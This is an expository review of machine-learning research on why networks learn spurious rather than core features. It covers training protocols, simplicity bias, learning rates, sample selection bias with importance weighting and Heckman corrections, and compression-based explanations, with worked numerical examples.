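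Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, report that in earlier research, large vision transformers learned local attention from about 300 million images but not from 1.2 million. They asked whether changing the training could produce local attention with far less data. For each attention head, they measured the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. A head that attended equally to all patches would score about 0.42 on their 8-by-8 grid.

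A small transformer was trained on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, with different combinations of three techniques. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. AutoAugment distorts shapes and colours, and label smoothing makes the target labels slightly less certain.

| Techniques added to basic training | Distance for the most local head | Test accuracy |
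|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 48.5% |
| Label smoothing | 0.315 | 49.2% |
| AutoAugment | 0.254 | 55.2% |
| AutoAugment and label smoothing | 0.210 | 55.6% |
| CutMix | 0.021 | 55.1% |
| All three | 0.008 | 63.4% |

CutMix and AutoAugment improved accuracy by almost the same amount, but only CutMix produced strongly local attention. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix forces the network to classify from part of an image, which rewards early layers for finding useful details in small regions. Neighbouring patches are 0.10 apart on the scale used for attention distance, so a head with an average distance of 0.021 places at least 79% of its attention on its own patch. This is narrower than a typical convolution, which combines neighbouring positions.

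The effect was much weaker on two other datasets. The three techniques together lowered the smallest distance from 0.317 to 0.199 on one and from 0.301 to 0.244 on the other. Each result comes from a single training run of a model with 2.4 million parameters. The experiments did not include a spurious feature, and local attention could make both small objects and background textures more available.

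### Three architectures on Boolean functions

It is hard to set a feature's availability precisely in photographs, so some researchers use strings of bits instead. A common task is *parity*, where the label depends on whether an odd or even number of certain bits are 1. XOR is the parity of two bits. Parity becomes hard with more bits because the relevant bits don't help predict the label unless all of them are used.

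*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used parity to compare a small transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network. Each feature was a string of d bits. About half the bits counted toward the parity, and the network had to learn which ones. Longer strings made the feature less available, and random label errors made it less predictive.

The transformer handled low predictivity better than the MLP did, but it handled low availability worse. The MLP often memorised wrong labels but made good use of extra data, reliably learning 16-bit features from 8,000 examples and 22-bit features from 80,000. The transformer also learned 16-bit features from 8,000 examples, but with 80,000 examples and the same 10,000 training steps, it reached only 50.6% accuracy on an 18-bit feature, even on the training data. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data,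 the longest feature the transformer could learn rose from 14 bits to 20. The extra data had slowed the transformer's training without making the problem unlearnable.

Another experiment combined five short features, each right 60% of the time, with a longer one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both the MLP and the transformer had trouble using the longer feature once it reached 10 bits, unless the short ones were only 2 bits long. Unlimited fresh examples improved the MLP's accuracy but often lowered the transformer's.

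These differences may not come from architecture alone. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP and a learning rate one third as large. It also used weight decay and dropout, which discourage memorisation, while the MLP used neither. Some of the transformer's tolerance for wrong labels could therefore come from these settings.

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory forward. They measured a function's simplicity by its *sensitivity*, the average number of bits in an input that would change the output if flipped alone. Four-bit parity has a sensitivity of 4, and a five-bit majority vote has a sensitivity of 1.9. The training data had correct labels, but some input bits were flipped at random. The networks then had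 to label clean inputs.

On majority votes with an odd number of bits, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned parity from noisy inputs more often than LSTMs did. But these functions are unusual, because the correct rule is also the best way to guess the label from a noisy input. For most functions, a rule simpler than the correct one guesses the label better.

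Suppose the label is 1 when at least two of four bits are 1, and each bit has a 32% chance of being flipped. If a noisy input contains a single 1, there is a 54% chance that the original had at least two. The best guess is therefore 1 unless all four noisy bits are 0. This rule has a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the true rule, and it mislabels every clean input with exactly one 1.

Peters and colleagues found the same problem with 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits. The transformers were nearly optimal on noisy inputs but generally failed to learn the true function. To isolate the role of simplicity, the researchers designed a function for which the true rule and a much less sensitive one were almost equally accurate on noisy data. Transformers learned the less sensitive rule, while LSTMs memorised the training data. Adding a loss term that rewarded sensitivity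 let transformers learn the true rule, but only at the right strength. The added term did not generally help with the four-bit vote, where the simpler rule is much more accurate on noisy data.

### Learned activation functions

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues changed a network's inductive bias more flexibly by replacing ReLU with an activation function learned for each task. The function consists of straight segments between about 50 points whose heights can be adjusted. An inner loop trains a new network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusts the function to improve that network's performance on validation data. Each round starts with new random weights, so the learned function should also work in later training runs.

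Teney and colleagues tested this on a ten-class version of Shah and colleagues' digits joined to photographs. A fully connected ReLU network again relied on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than chance (10%). Teney and colleagues then learned an activation function using validation images in which only the photograph was informative. With this function, the network relied more on the photograph, but it was still less accurate than a ReLU network trained on data where the digit was uninformative. With enough further training, it went back to relying mainly on the digit.

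Both networks used gradient descent, so the change of preference came from the architecture. Teney and colleagues argue that simplicity bias depends on how many settings of the weights produce simple functions. When they randomly perturbed the weights of trained networks, the networks with the best learned activations tended to compute more complex functions than ReLU networks did. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* had similarly reported earlier that networks preferred simple cues such as colour when several cues were equally predictive, and that far more of the possible weight settings gave solutions that used these simple cues. The return to the digit suggests that the course of training matters too.

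Learned activations also helped with algorithmic tasks. On modular addition, a network with a learned activation converged about ten times as fast as one with ReLU. Across 22 such tasks, a single shared activation averaged 61.5% of the best speed or accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. But learned activations brought little benefit for ordinary image classification, where a search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use.

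### Large learning rates

Changing the learning rate is much simpler than learning a new activation function. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found that larger learning rates generally made networks rely less on spurious features, as long as training remained stable (*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*). This held for fully connected and convolutional networks, and for a pretrained transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds.

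Learning rate changed accuracy on balanced test sets by as much as 50 percentage points. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, where the colour differed from the one usually paired with the digit in 2.5% of training images. Accuracy differed between the best and worst learning rates by about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50. Results about how networks behave by default may therefore hold only for particular settings.

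The proposed explanation begins early in training, when the network follows the spurious feature and gets minority examples wrong. A large learning rate makes the outputs grow quickly, so the network makes these errors with very high confidence. Minority examples then dominate the loss and its gradient, as if they had been given extra weight.

In the linear example with a 10% minority and a spurious feature three times as large, the minority accounts for about 95% of the total loss after the first step when the learning rate is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, its share never reaches 70%. Across several image datasets, the largest share that minority examples reached during training was strongly correlated with final accuracy on balanced data. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that this does not yet fully explain how the optimisation works.

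### When a weaker simplicity bias helps

Simplicity bias is useful when the core feature is the simplest pattern that fits, especially if data is scarce or labels are unreliable. In Paren's experiments, 8,000 examples covered only about an eighth of the possible 16-bit strings, yet both networks learned the rule for all of them instead of memorising the examples. With noisy labels, the MLP was more likely to memorise.

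A weaker bias helps when the shortcut is simpler than the core feature, or when small changes in the input should cause abrupt changes in the output, as can happen with tables of customer or housing records. On 16 tabular datasets, Teney and colleagues found that ordinary MLPs generally did worse than decision trees and that learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied by dataset, and ReLU did quite well where simple functions were most accurate.

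Reducing a network's preference for simple functions does not by itself make it prefer the core feature, because memorising individual examples is also a complex solution. In the experiment with digits and photographs, Teney and colleagues had to supply validation images that showed which half should count. Training with a large learning rate does not require such images, but it works through the network's errors on minority examples, and there are no such errors during training if the collection procedure has left those examples out.

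## How selective sampling distorts the training data

A collection procedure can make some kinds of example rare without removing them entirely, and basic probability gives the size of the resulting distortion. Let x be the input, y the label and P(x, y) their distribution in the population. The selection variable s is 1 for examples that enter the dataset and 0 for the rest. There are two ways to write the probability that a randomly drawn example has input x and label y and also enters the dataset: P(s = 1 | x, y) P(x, y) and P(x, y | s = 1) P(s = 1). Setting them equal gives the distribution of the training data:

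P(x, y | s = 1) = P(s = 1 | x, y) P(x, y) / P(s = 1).

A classifier has to estimate P(y | x), the probability of each label for a given input. With two labels, 1 and 0, dividing the formula for one label by the formula for the other shows how selection changes the odds:

odds in the training data = r(x) × odds in the population,

where the odds are P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) and

r(x) = P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y = 0).

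If r(x) is 1 for every input, P(y | x) is the same in the training data as in the population.

### Four kinds of selection

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguishes four cases, which differ in what they do to this ratio:

| Selection depends on | Example | P(y given x) in the training data | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keeping every tenth photograph | Unchanged | Missing completely at random |
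| The input only | Taking more photographs in daylight than at dusk | Unchanged | Missing at random, or covariate shift |
| The label only | Keeping all waterbirds but a tenth of landbirds | Odds change by the same factor for every input | Target shift |
| Both, or something unobserved | Keeping birds mostly when they look typical to an expert in the field | Odds can change by a different factor for each input | Missing not at random |

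Selection based on the label is fairly easy to undo. If the collector keeps all waterbirds but only a tenth of landbirds, the odds of "waterbird" rise tenfold for every image. An image with a 20% chance of showing a waterbird in the population has a 71% chance in the training data. A developer who knows the two rates can correct for this by dividing the model's odds by ten.

When selection depends on both the input and the label, no single factor corrects the bias. Zadrozny concludes that the right mapping then cannot be learned without extra variables that account for the selection and are recorded even for the examples left out. A developer who has these variables can add them to the input, which makes r(x) equal to 1. For a model that predicts the side effects of a treatment, these variables would include whatever doctors consider when they decide whom to treat.

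Even if selection leaves P(y | x) unchanged, it can affect the model. Zadrozny tested this on census records by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people. Logistic regression, which estimates P(y | x) directly, did worse with a small biased sample than with an unbiased one, but the gap shrank as the sample grew. The gap did not shrink for a support vector machine that adds up its errors over the training examples. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent once the label is known, made more errors as the biased sample grew. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) also averages the loss over examples, so when a network cannot fit every example well, common kinds of input have more influence on what it learns.

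### A correlation made by selection

Suppose a population contains 1,000 examples of each combination of bird and background. A collector keeps each example with probability 0.9 if bird and background match and 0.1 if they do not. On average, this gives the following sample:

| Bird | Background | Population | Chance of selection | Sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 | 1.11 |
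| Waterbird | Water | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 | 1.11 |
| Landbird | Water | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Waterbird | Land | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

In the population, predicting the label from the background is correct 50% of the time. In the sample, it is correct for 1,800 of 2,000 examples, or 90%. Half the sample still shows waterbirds and half still shows water, so counting birds and backgrounds separately would not reveal the correlation between them.

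Whether selective sampling changes P(y | x) here depends on how much of the bird the model can detect. If every image shows the bird clearly, the input determines the label, and selection depends only on the input. A model that uses the whole image can then learn the correct rule. But for a model that extracts only the background, water raises the probability of "waterbird" from 50% to 90%.

Selective sampling can change which label is more likely for a blurred image. Suppose that in the population, a certain blurred shape on water is a waterbird 40% of the time. The collector, who saw the real bird, was nine times as likely to keep the image if it showed a waterbird. This selection multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the probability to 86% in the training data. Even a model that fits the training data perfectly would usually call this shape a waterbird, although it is more often a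 landbird in the population.

### Importance weights

A developer who knows the selection probabilities can reverse the distortion. Rearranging the formula for the training distribution gives

P(x, y) = [P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y)] × P(x, y | s = 1).

The factor in square brackets is the *importance weight*. Multiplying each training example's loss by its weight makes the expected average loss equal to the average loss in the population. P(s = 1) is the same for every example, so the developer can drop it and weight each example by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

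In the bird example, these weights are 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 for matching examples and 1/0.1 = 10 for the others. Each combination then has a total weight of 1,000, as in the population, and predictions based on the background are correct for only half the total weight.

The correction makes estimates less precise, because half the total weight now falls on just 200 examples. If the losses of individual examples all have variance v, their weighted average has variance v Σw² / (Σw)², where w stands for the weights. A plain average of n examples has variance v/n. The weighted sample is therefore as precise as an unweighted one of size

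(Σw)² / Σw² = 4,000² / (1,800 × 1.11² + 200 × 10²) ≈ 720.

This is the *effective sample size*. Collecting more matching examples would barely increase it, and with only 200 mismatched examples it could not exceed 800 however many matching ones were added. If the chances of selection were 0.99 for matching examples and 0.01 for mismatched ones, the sample would still contain 2,000 examples, but its effective size would be about 79. Weighting the four Waterbirds groups equally would give an effective size of about 650 out of 4,795 examples.

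Zadrozny recommends keeping each example with a probability proportional to its weight and discarding the rest. In the bird example, one round would keep all 200 mismatched examples and about 200 of the matching ones.

Another option is to accept some bias in return for precision. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* describes raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots in the bird example gives weights of about 1.05 and 3.16. The effective sample size rises to 1,600, but the background is right for 75% of the total weight, compared with 90% in the original sample and 50% in the population.

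These calculations concern the loss a developer trains the network to minimise. In large networks trained until they fit every example, the weights given to the examples can lose much of their effect on the final model.

### Examples with no chance of selection

Importance weighting requires every kind of example in the population to have a chance of selection greater than zero, a condition called *overlap*. If the collector discarded every mismatched bird, the weight for those examples would be 1/0, and the training data would contain no such examples to apply it to.

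Several biased datasets can sometimes provide overlap together. Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, assume that the developer knows how selection worked in each dataset, up to a constant. The datasets must jointly cover the population and be linked by shared kinds of example. For instance, a dataset of birds on water and another of birds on land cover all four combinations of bird type and background, but they can't be used to estimate how common one background is relative to the other. A third dataset of waterbirds on both backgrounds would supply that ratio.

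Under these conditions and some technical ones, Laforgue and Clémençon prove that the error from limited data shrinks at the same rate as it would without selection bias. They add that no method can offer statistical guarantees if the developer knows nothing about how the data were selected.

### Weights that are slightly wrong

Developers usually have to estimate the chances of selection, and small errors matter most where those chances are low. Suppose the true chances in the bird example are 0.9 and 0.1, but a developer estimates 0.85 and 0.05. The weight of a matching example rises by 6%, from 1.11 to 1.18, while the weight of a mismatched one doubles from 10 to 20. Matching examples then carry only 35% of the total weight, so a model could learn to predict the opposite of what the background suggests.

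Cortes, Mohri and colleagues analysed such errors in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008). If p is the true chance of selection and q is the estimate, the weight is off by |p − q|/(pq). This is at most B²|p − q|, where B is the largest value of 1/p or 1/q in the training set. They assumed that selection depends only on the input and estimated its probability by comparing the labelled sample with a larger unlabelled one from the population. For kernel methods, a class of models simpler than deep networks, they proved that using estimated instead of exact weights changes the expected loss by at most an amount roughly proportional to

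(B²/λ) √(log m / n₀).

Here λ is the strength of the penalty on complex solutions, m is the number of distinct inputs in the training set, and n₀ is how often the rarest of them appears in the unlabelled sample. If B doubles, n₀ has to be about 16 times as large to keep the same guarantee.

This method works by counting repeated inputs, but two photographs are almost never identical. Cortes and colleagues therefore grouped similar inputs and estimated one selection probability per group. On nine regression datasets with artificial selection, both the exact weights and the grouped estimates always reduced the error. Another method, kernel mean matching, chooses weights that make the average features of the training data match those of the unlabelled sample. On four of the nine datasets, its error was higher than with no weights. The researchers had picked forms of selection for which exact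 weights helped most, so the gains would probably be smaller with other forms of selection.

*Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) also notes that reweighting limited data produces large estimation errors when selection is strong. Liu, Ziebart and other researchers respond by training for the worst plausible case. In *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (Du and Wu, 2021), an inner step finds the selection probabilities, within a fixed distance of the estimates, that maximize the loss, and an outer step adjusts the model to reduce that loss. With a distance of 0.05, a mismatched bird's weight could range from 6.7 to 20. Without unlabelled data, Du and Wu assume that similar examples have the same chance of selection and that none of these chances is far from the average.

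### Annotators who could see the pictures

The rules for building a dataset do not always reveal what selection depended on. ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each class and hired annotators to confirm which ones showed it. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, asked how the dataset would look if its makers had selected images by caption alone. From LAION, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, they took the images whose captions contained a class name and closely matched the class's definition. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

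Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had nearly the same accuracy on both datasets, so LAIONet's images did not seem harder in general. But in almost two-thirds of the classes, they were significantly more varied than ImageNet's.

Shirali and Hardt attribute this to the variable used to select the pictures. A caption contains little information about how a picture looks, so selecting by caption cannot strongly favour pictures of a particular kind. Annotators who see the picture can favour typical views of an object, even if they only mean to check the label.

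To test this, Shirali and Hardt used three versions of ImageNetV2, a later recreation of ImageNet's test set, that differ in how many annotators had agreed that each image belonged to its class. The images were about as varied as LAIONet's when average agreement was 73%, but less varied and closer to the original ImageNet when it was 93%. They also searched LAION for the captions most similar to those of ImageNet pictures. The images they found were still more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of classes.

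LAION's makers also selected images partly by their content, using CLIP to remove those that did not match their captions. The comparison therefore shows the effect of stronger image-based selection relative to weaker selection, not relative to none.

### Selection on something unobserved

Importance weights based on the recorded inputs fail when selection also depends on something unrecorded that affects the outcome. For example, a bank learns how profitable a loan is only if it grants it. Suppose its loan officers interview applicants and approve some with weak written applications because they seem reliable. If the officers judge well, these borrowers will be more profitable than the rejected applicants with equally weak applications would have been. Giving these borrowers extra weight can make weak applications as common in the training data as among all applicants, but the weak applications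 in the data still come only from unusually reliable people.

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treats this as a regression with a missing variable and shows how to estimate that variable. The model has two equations:

s = 1 if g(w) + u > 0, and y = f(x) + ε.

Here y is a numerical outcome, such as profit, and f(x) is its average in the population for input x. The list w contains x and any other recorded variables that affect selection. The terms u and ε stand for unrecorded influences on selection and on the outcome. Both follow normal distributions, u with standard deviation 1 and ε with standard deviation σ, and their correlation is ρ. Among the selected examples, the average outcome is

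E[y | x, w, s = 1] = f(x) + ρσM(g(w)), where M(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t).

φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. M is the *inverse Mills ratio*, which is large when selection was unlikely. It is about 0.195 for an example with a 90% chance of selection, 0.798 at 50% and 1.755 at 10%. An applicant who gets a loan despite a 10% chance probably made an excellent impression, so u is large. If ρ is positive, ε tends to be large too.

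Heckman's correction takes two steps. The analyst first fits a model that predicts selection from w, using both selected and unselected examples, and calculates M for each selected example. The analyst then fits the outcome to x and M, and the coefficient of M estimates ρσ. Predictions for the population use f(x) alone.

For this to work reliably, w should contain an *instrument*, a variable that affects the outcome only through selection. Suppose the bank randomly assigns applicants to a strict or a lenient officer. Among applicants with identical written applications, the strict officer approves 10% and the lenient one 90%. If the strict officer's borrowers bring in $780 more on average than the lenient officer's, then ρσ is 780/(1.755 − 0.195) = $500. The lenient officer's borrowers therefore bring in 500 × 0.195, or about $98, more than the population average, and the analyst can subtract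 this amount.

Without an instrument, M depends only on x. A flexible model can then learn the correction as part of f(x), and only the assumption of normal distributions helps separate the two. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) addresses the related problem of choosing which selection features should also enter the outcome equation.

### Heckman's correction in a deep network

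In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) replaced f with a deep network and kept a linear model for selection. Howe trained five such networks from different random starting weights and used them together to produce a prediction and an interval meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time.

In the main experiment, x was a single number between −3 and 3, and the outcome was sin(1.5x) + 0.5x plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. About half of 2,000 examples entered the training set, and the chance of selection fell from roughly 95% to 5% as x increased. The correlation ρ was 0.9. Howe measured how often the intervals contained the outcome, and how far the average prediction was from the truth, where the chance of selection was at most 30%:

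| Method | Instrument | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Exact importance weights | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Two-step correction | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Two-step correction | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Joint correction | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

Exact importance weights made the predictions worse. They gave the most weight to examples that had been unlikely to be selected, whose noise was furthest from its usual average of zero. The ordinary networks all learned the same biased average, so their close agreement made their intervals too narrow.

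The joint correction fits both equations at once. With an instrument, its intervals contained 89.1% of outcomes, but only after Howe fixed ρ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data, because otherwise the network tended to absorb the correction. Without an instrument, the five networks' predictions varied so much that their wide intervals contained most outcomes, even though the average prediction had a large error. Good coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that the correction has worked.

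Howe also imposed artificial selection on real data about California housing and wine quality. In regions where selection was unlikely, the two-step correction had the lowest calibration error of the methods trained on selected data. Its error was 0.051 on housing and 0.138 on wine, compared with 0.201 and 0.223 for ordinary networks. When selection was unrelated to the noise, the correction helped little, and importance weighting is the simpler choice in such cases.

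Howe applied the classic Heckman model, without an instrument, to published benchmark results, which researchers tend to report for only some datasets. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of +1 or −1, a common sign that selection cannot be separated from outcome in the data.

The method assumes normally distributed noise of constant size, a linear selection rule and a valid instrument. Howe suggests that the sensor, site or annotator that produced an example could serve as the instrument. The site would not have been a valid instrument for the pneumonia detector, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the hospital was related to the outcome as well as to selection.

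Classification needs a different correction. In a linear regression, ε is added to the outcome, so the analyst can subtract its average. In a logistic classifier, ε is inside a curved function, so the inverse Mills ratio no longer gives the right correction, as Mai, Du and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias*. Greene's method instead estimates the joint probability of label and selection by averaging over many random values of ε. Mai and colleagues extend it by training one classifier to predict the missing labels and another to estimate the probability of selection. Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Heckman-Type Selection Models*, model each environment as a sample with its own selection probabilities, for both numerical and categorical outcomes.

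Heckman's two-step method and the extension by Mai and colleagues both need the inputs for examples whose outcomes are missing. A bank has these inputs in the applications it rejected, but a bird photographer has no record of the pictures never taken.

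## How model preference, sample size and imbalance combine

The feature a network learns depends on its inductive bias, how selection distorted the sample, and the sample's size. Marty and colleagues treat learning as data compression, which lets them combine all three in one formula.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training images, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a model that predicts labels from images, then uses it to encode the labels. A label to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. If the labels are partly random, no model can avoid some of this cost. Leaving that part out, the expected total for N examples is

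total cost = L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D is the average number of excess bits per label. The theory predicts that a network will learn the model with the lowest total. Inductive bias enters through L, because a function that is simple for one architecture can be complicated for another. Selection enters through D, because it determines how well each feature predicts the labels in the sample.

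### A worked example with three models

Three models could classify the images in a task like Waterbirds. The spurious model uses the background and the robust model uses the bird. The third model also infers which environment an image came from, much as the pneumonia detector identified the hospital.

| Model | L (bits) | D (bits per label) | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
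|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 100 | 0.3 | 400 | 3,100 | 30,100 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Environment | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The spurious and robust models need the same total number of bits when 100 + 0.3N = 1,000 + 0.05N, which gives N = 3,600. The robust and environment models need the same number at N = 80,000. The robust model needs the fewest bits only between these sizes. With less data, its better predictions save fewer bits than the extra 900 needed to describe it. With more data, the environment model needs the fewest bits, although it may fail in a new environment. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a network from complex features that are specific to an environment.

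Selection changes the lower limit. If the image fully determines the label and the background is wrong for a share q of the examples, the best background-only model has an excess of −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits. An excess of 0.3 bits corresponds to a minority of about 5%, as in Waterbirds. With the other numbers unchanged, the robust model would overtake the spurious one at about 1,300 examples for a 20% minority and about 29,000 for a 1% minority. Below about 0.7%, the robust model would never need the fewest total bits. The limit also depends on the inductive bias. If another architecture needed only 400 bits for the robust model, the switch would come at 1,200 examples instead of 3,600.

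### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on networks that had to sort handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The images came from two environments. In one, green went with the lower label and red with the higher, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the first test, shape always gave the right label, while colour alone gave it 75% of the time because three quarters of the images came from one environment. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more.

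In the second test, half the images came from each environment, so colour alone could not predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted them correctly only 85% of the time. A watermark in the last column of pixels identified the environment, using one of 50 random patterns specific to that environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine environment and colour to get every label right. Networks relied on shape at intermediate sample sizes and on the watermarks when trained on more data.

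To estimate L for a feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other features so that only this one was informative. They trained a network on a few examples and measured its loss on the next block of examples. They then trained a new network on all the examples so far, measured its loss on the next, larger block, and repeated the process. L is the total loss on these unseen blocks minus the final network's loss on the same blocks. If the early networks lose half a bit more per label than the final network on the first 200 examples, and there is no difference afterwards, L is 100 bits. A feature is therefore simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

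Earlier researchers had used description length in similar ways. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) recommends it for measuring inductive bias because it captures how quickly a learner finds a regularity. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied it to the language model GPT-2. Across the paper's tasks, the spurious feature's description length ranged from about a fifth of the target feature's to more than five times the target feature's.

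Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermark patterns. For each setting, they compared the sample size at which the model favored by the theory changed with the sample size at which trained networks changed the feature they mainly relied on. The two sizes had a correlation of 0.976. Since L came from the learning curves of the same kind of network, the experiment mainly tested whether the theory predicts which feature networks rely on when several are available.

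The networks changed features gradually, while the theory predicts a jump because each of its models uses a separate set of features. The experiments used only small fully connected networks, since estimating L requires training many networks from scratch.

More training data does not help a learner choose the core feature if the shortcut predicts the training labels better. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses two binary features, either of which can be wrong. If the core feature is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%, a learner that picks whichever feature makes fewer training errors has at least a 54% chance of picking the shortcut with 100 examples, and at least a 99% chance with 600. Whether this does harm depends on how often the shortcut is right where the model is used. At 85%, a model that uses the shortcut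 still makes fewer errors than one that uses the core feature, but at 35% it is wrong on 65% of examples.

### Geometric and statistical skews

In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, apart from a few labelling errors. Before 2020, researchers mostly explained models' reliance on spurious features by assuming that the core feature was unreliable or that the spurious one was simpler. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that a linear classifier can rely on a spurious feature even when neither is true, and identified two causes, *statistical skew* and *geometric skew*.

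The statistical skew is the slow decay of the spurious weight described earlier. If p is the majority's share and t the training time, the ratio of the spurious term to the core term is at most proportional to ln(p/(1 − p))/ln t. This bound is zero when the groups are equal in size and about 1.6 times as large for a 1% minority as for a 5% one.

The geometric skew affects even the maximum-margin classifier, which ignored the spurious feature in the earlier linear example. The core feature was equally strong in every image in that example, but its strength varies in real images. Nagarajan and colleagues found that classifying more digits by the core feature alone required larger weights, possibly because bigger samples contain harder examples. If so, a large majority group would contain harder examples than a small minority group.

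Suppose the spurious feature is always +1 or −1, and the core feature has a strength of 0.2 in the faintest majority bird and 1 in the faintest minority bird. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 5 to give every example a margin of at least 1. With both features, the conditions for these two birds are

0.2w_c + w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − w_s ≥ 1.

The smallest solution has a core weight of 5/3 and a spurious weight of 2/3, with a combined length of only 1.8. It classifies the whole training set correctly, but it misclassifies a new minority bird with a core strength of 0.2, whose margin is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. If the training set had included a minority bird that faint, the maximum-margin classifier would have had no spurious weight.

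Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version for a spurious feature of this kind. Let r be the length of the smallest core-only weights that classify the minority, divided by the length of those that classify all the data. The spurious weight then satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

If the minority is as hard to classify as the full dataset, r is 1 and the spurious weight must be zero or negative. If r is below 1/16, the weight exceeds 0.5, so a margin of 1 becomes negative when the spurious feature is reversed.

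They also proved that linear classifiers do not fail in these simple tasks if neither skew is present. In their experiments, neural networks failed in less obvious cases. They tinted cat and dog photographs so that most training images were bluish and a few were greenish, with no correlation between tint and label. A ResNet's accuracy still fell by about 20% or more when all the test images were greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this drop to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

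### Larger models and memorised minorities

Larger models have more capacity to memorise the minority examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) varied model size while weighting the training loss so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. The widest networks fitted every training image and had higher average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy fell below 40%.

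On Waterbirds, the researchers trained linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a fixed network. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4%, with 90 combinations. It was at most 57.6% for classifiers large enough to fit every training image.

They explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorise. In one of their artificial datasets, 10% of the 3,000 examples belong to the minority. The core feature is noisy, and the best rule based on it is right only about 84% of the time. A large model that uses it must memorise the other 480 or so examples. The spurious feature fits almost the entire majority, so a model that uses it must memorise only the 300 minority examples. Memorising an example requires extra weight, and training favours small weights, so the large model uses the spurious feature. A small model cannot memorise this many examples, so the weighted loss pushes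 it toward the core feature. If the groups were equal in size, using the spurious feature would require memorising 1,500 examples. In experiments with equal groups, larger models did better on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that such a failure occurs in linear classifiers with many noise inputs, although the proof requires a minority of at most 1 in 2,001 examples. The result holds with or without the group weights because both versions of training approach the same maximum-margin classifier. Removing majority examples does change this classifier, and it improved the worst-group accuracy of large models.

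Later experiments limit the claim that larger models do worse on minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues found the effect only with the weighted loss, while ordinary ERM gave poor worst-group accuracy at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ERM on more architectures and found that larger models never did worse on the worst group. Among pretrained models, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset about the logical relation between two sentences. Size made little difference for models trained from scratch. The compression theory may explain why pretraining helps, since a pretrained network already contains part of the description of a complex feature, which lowers that feature's L.

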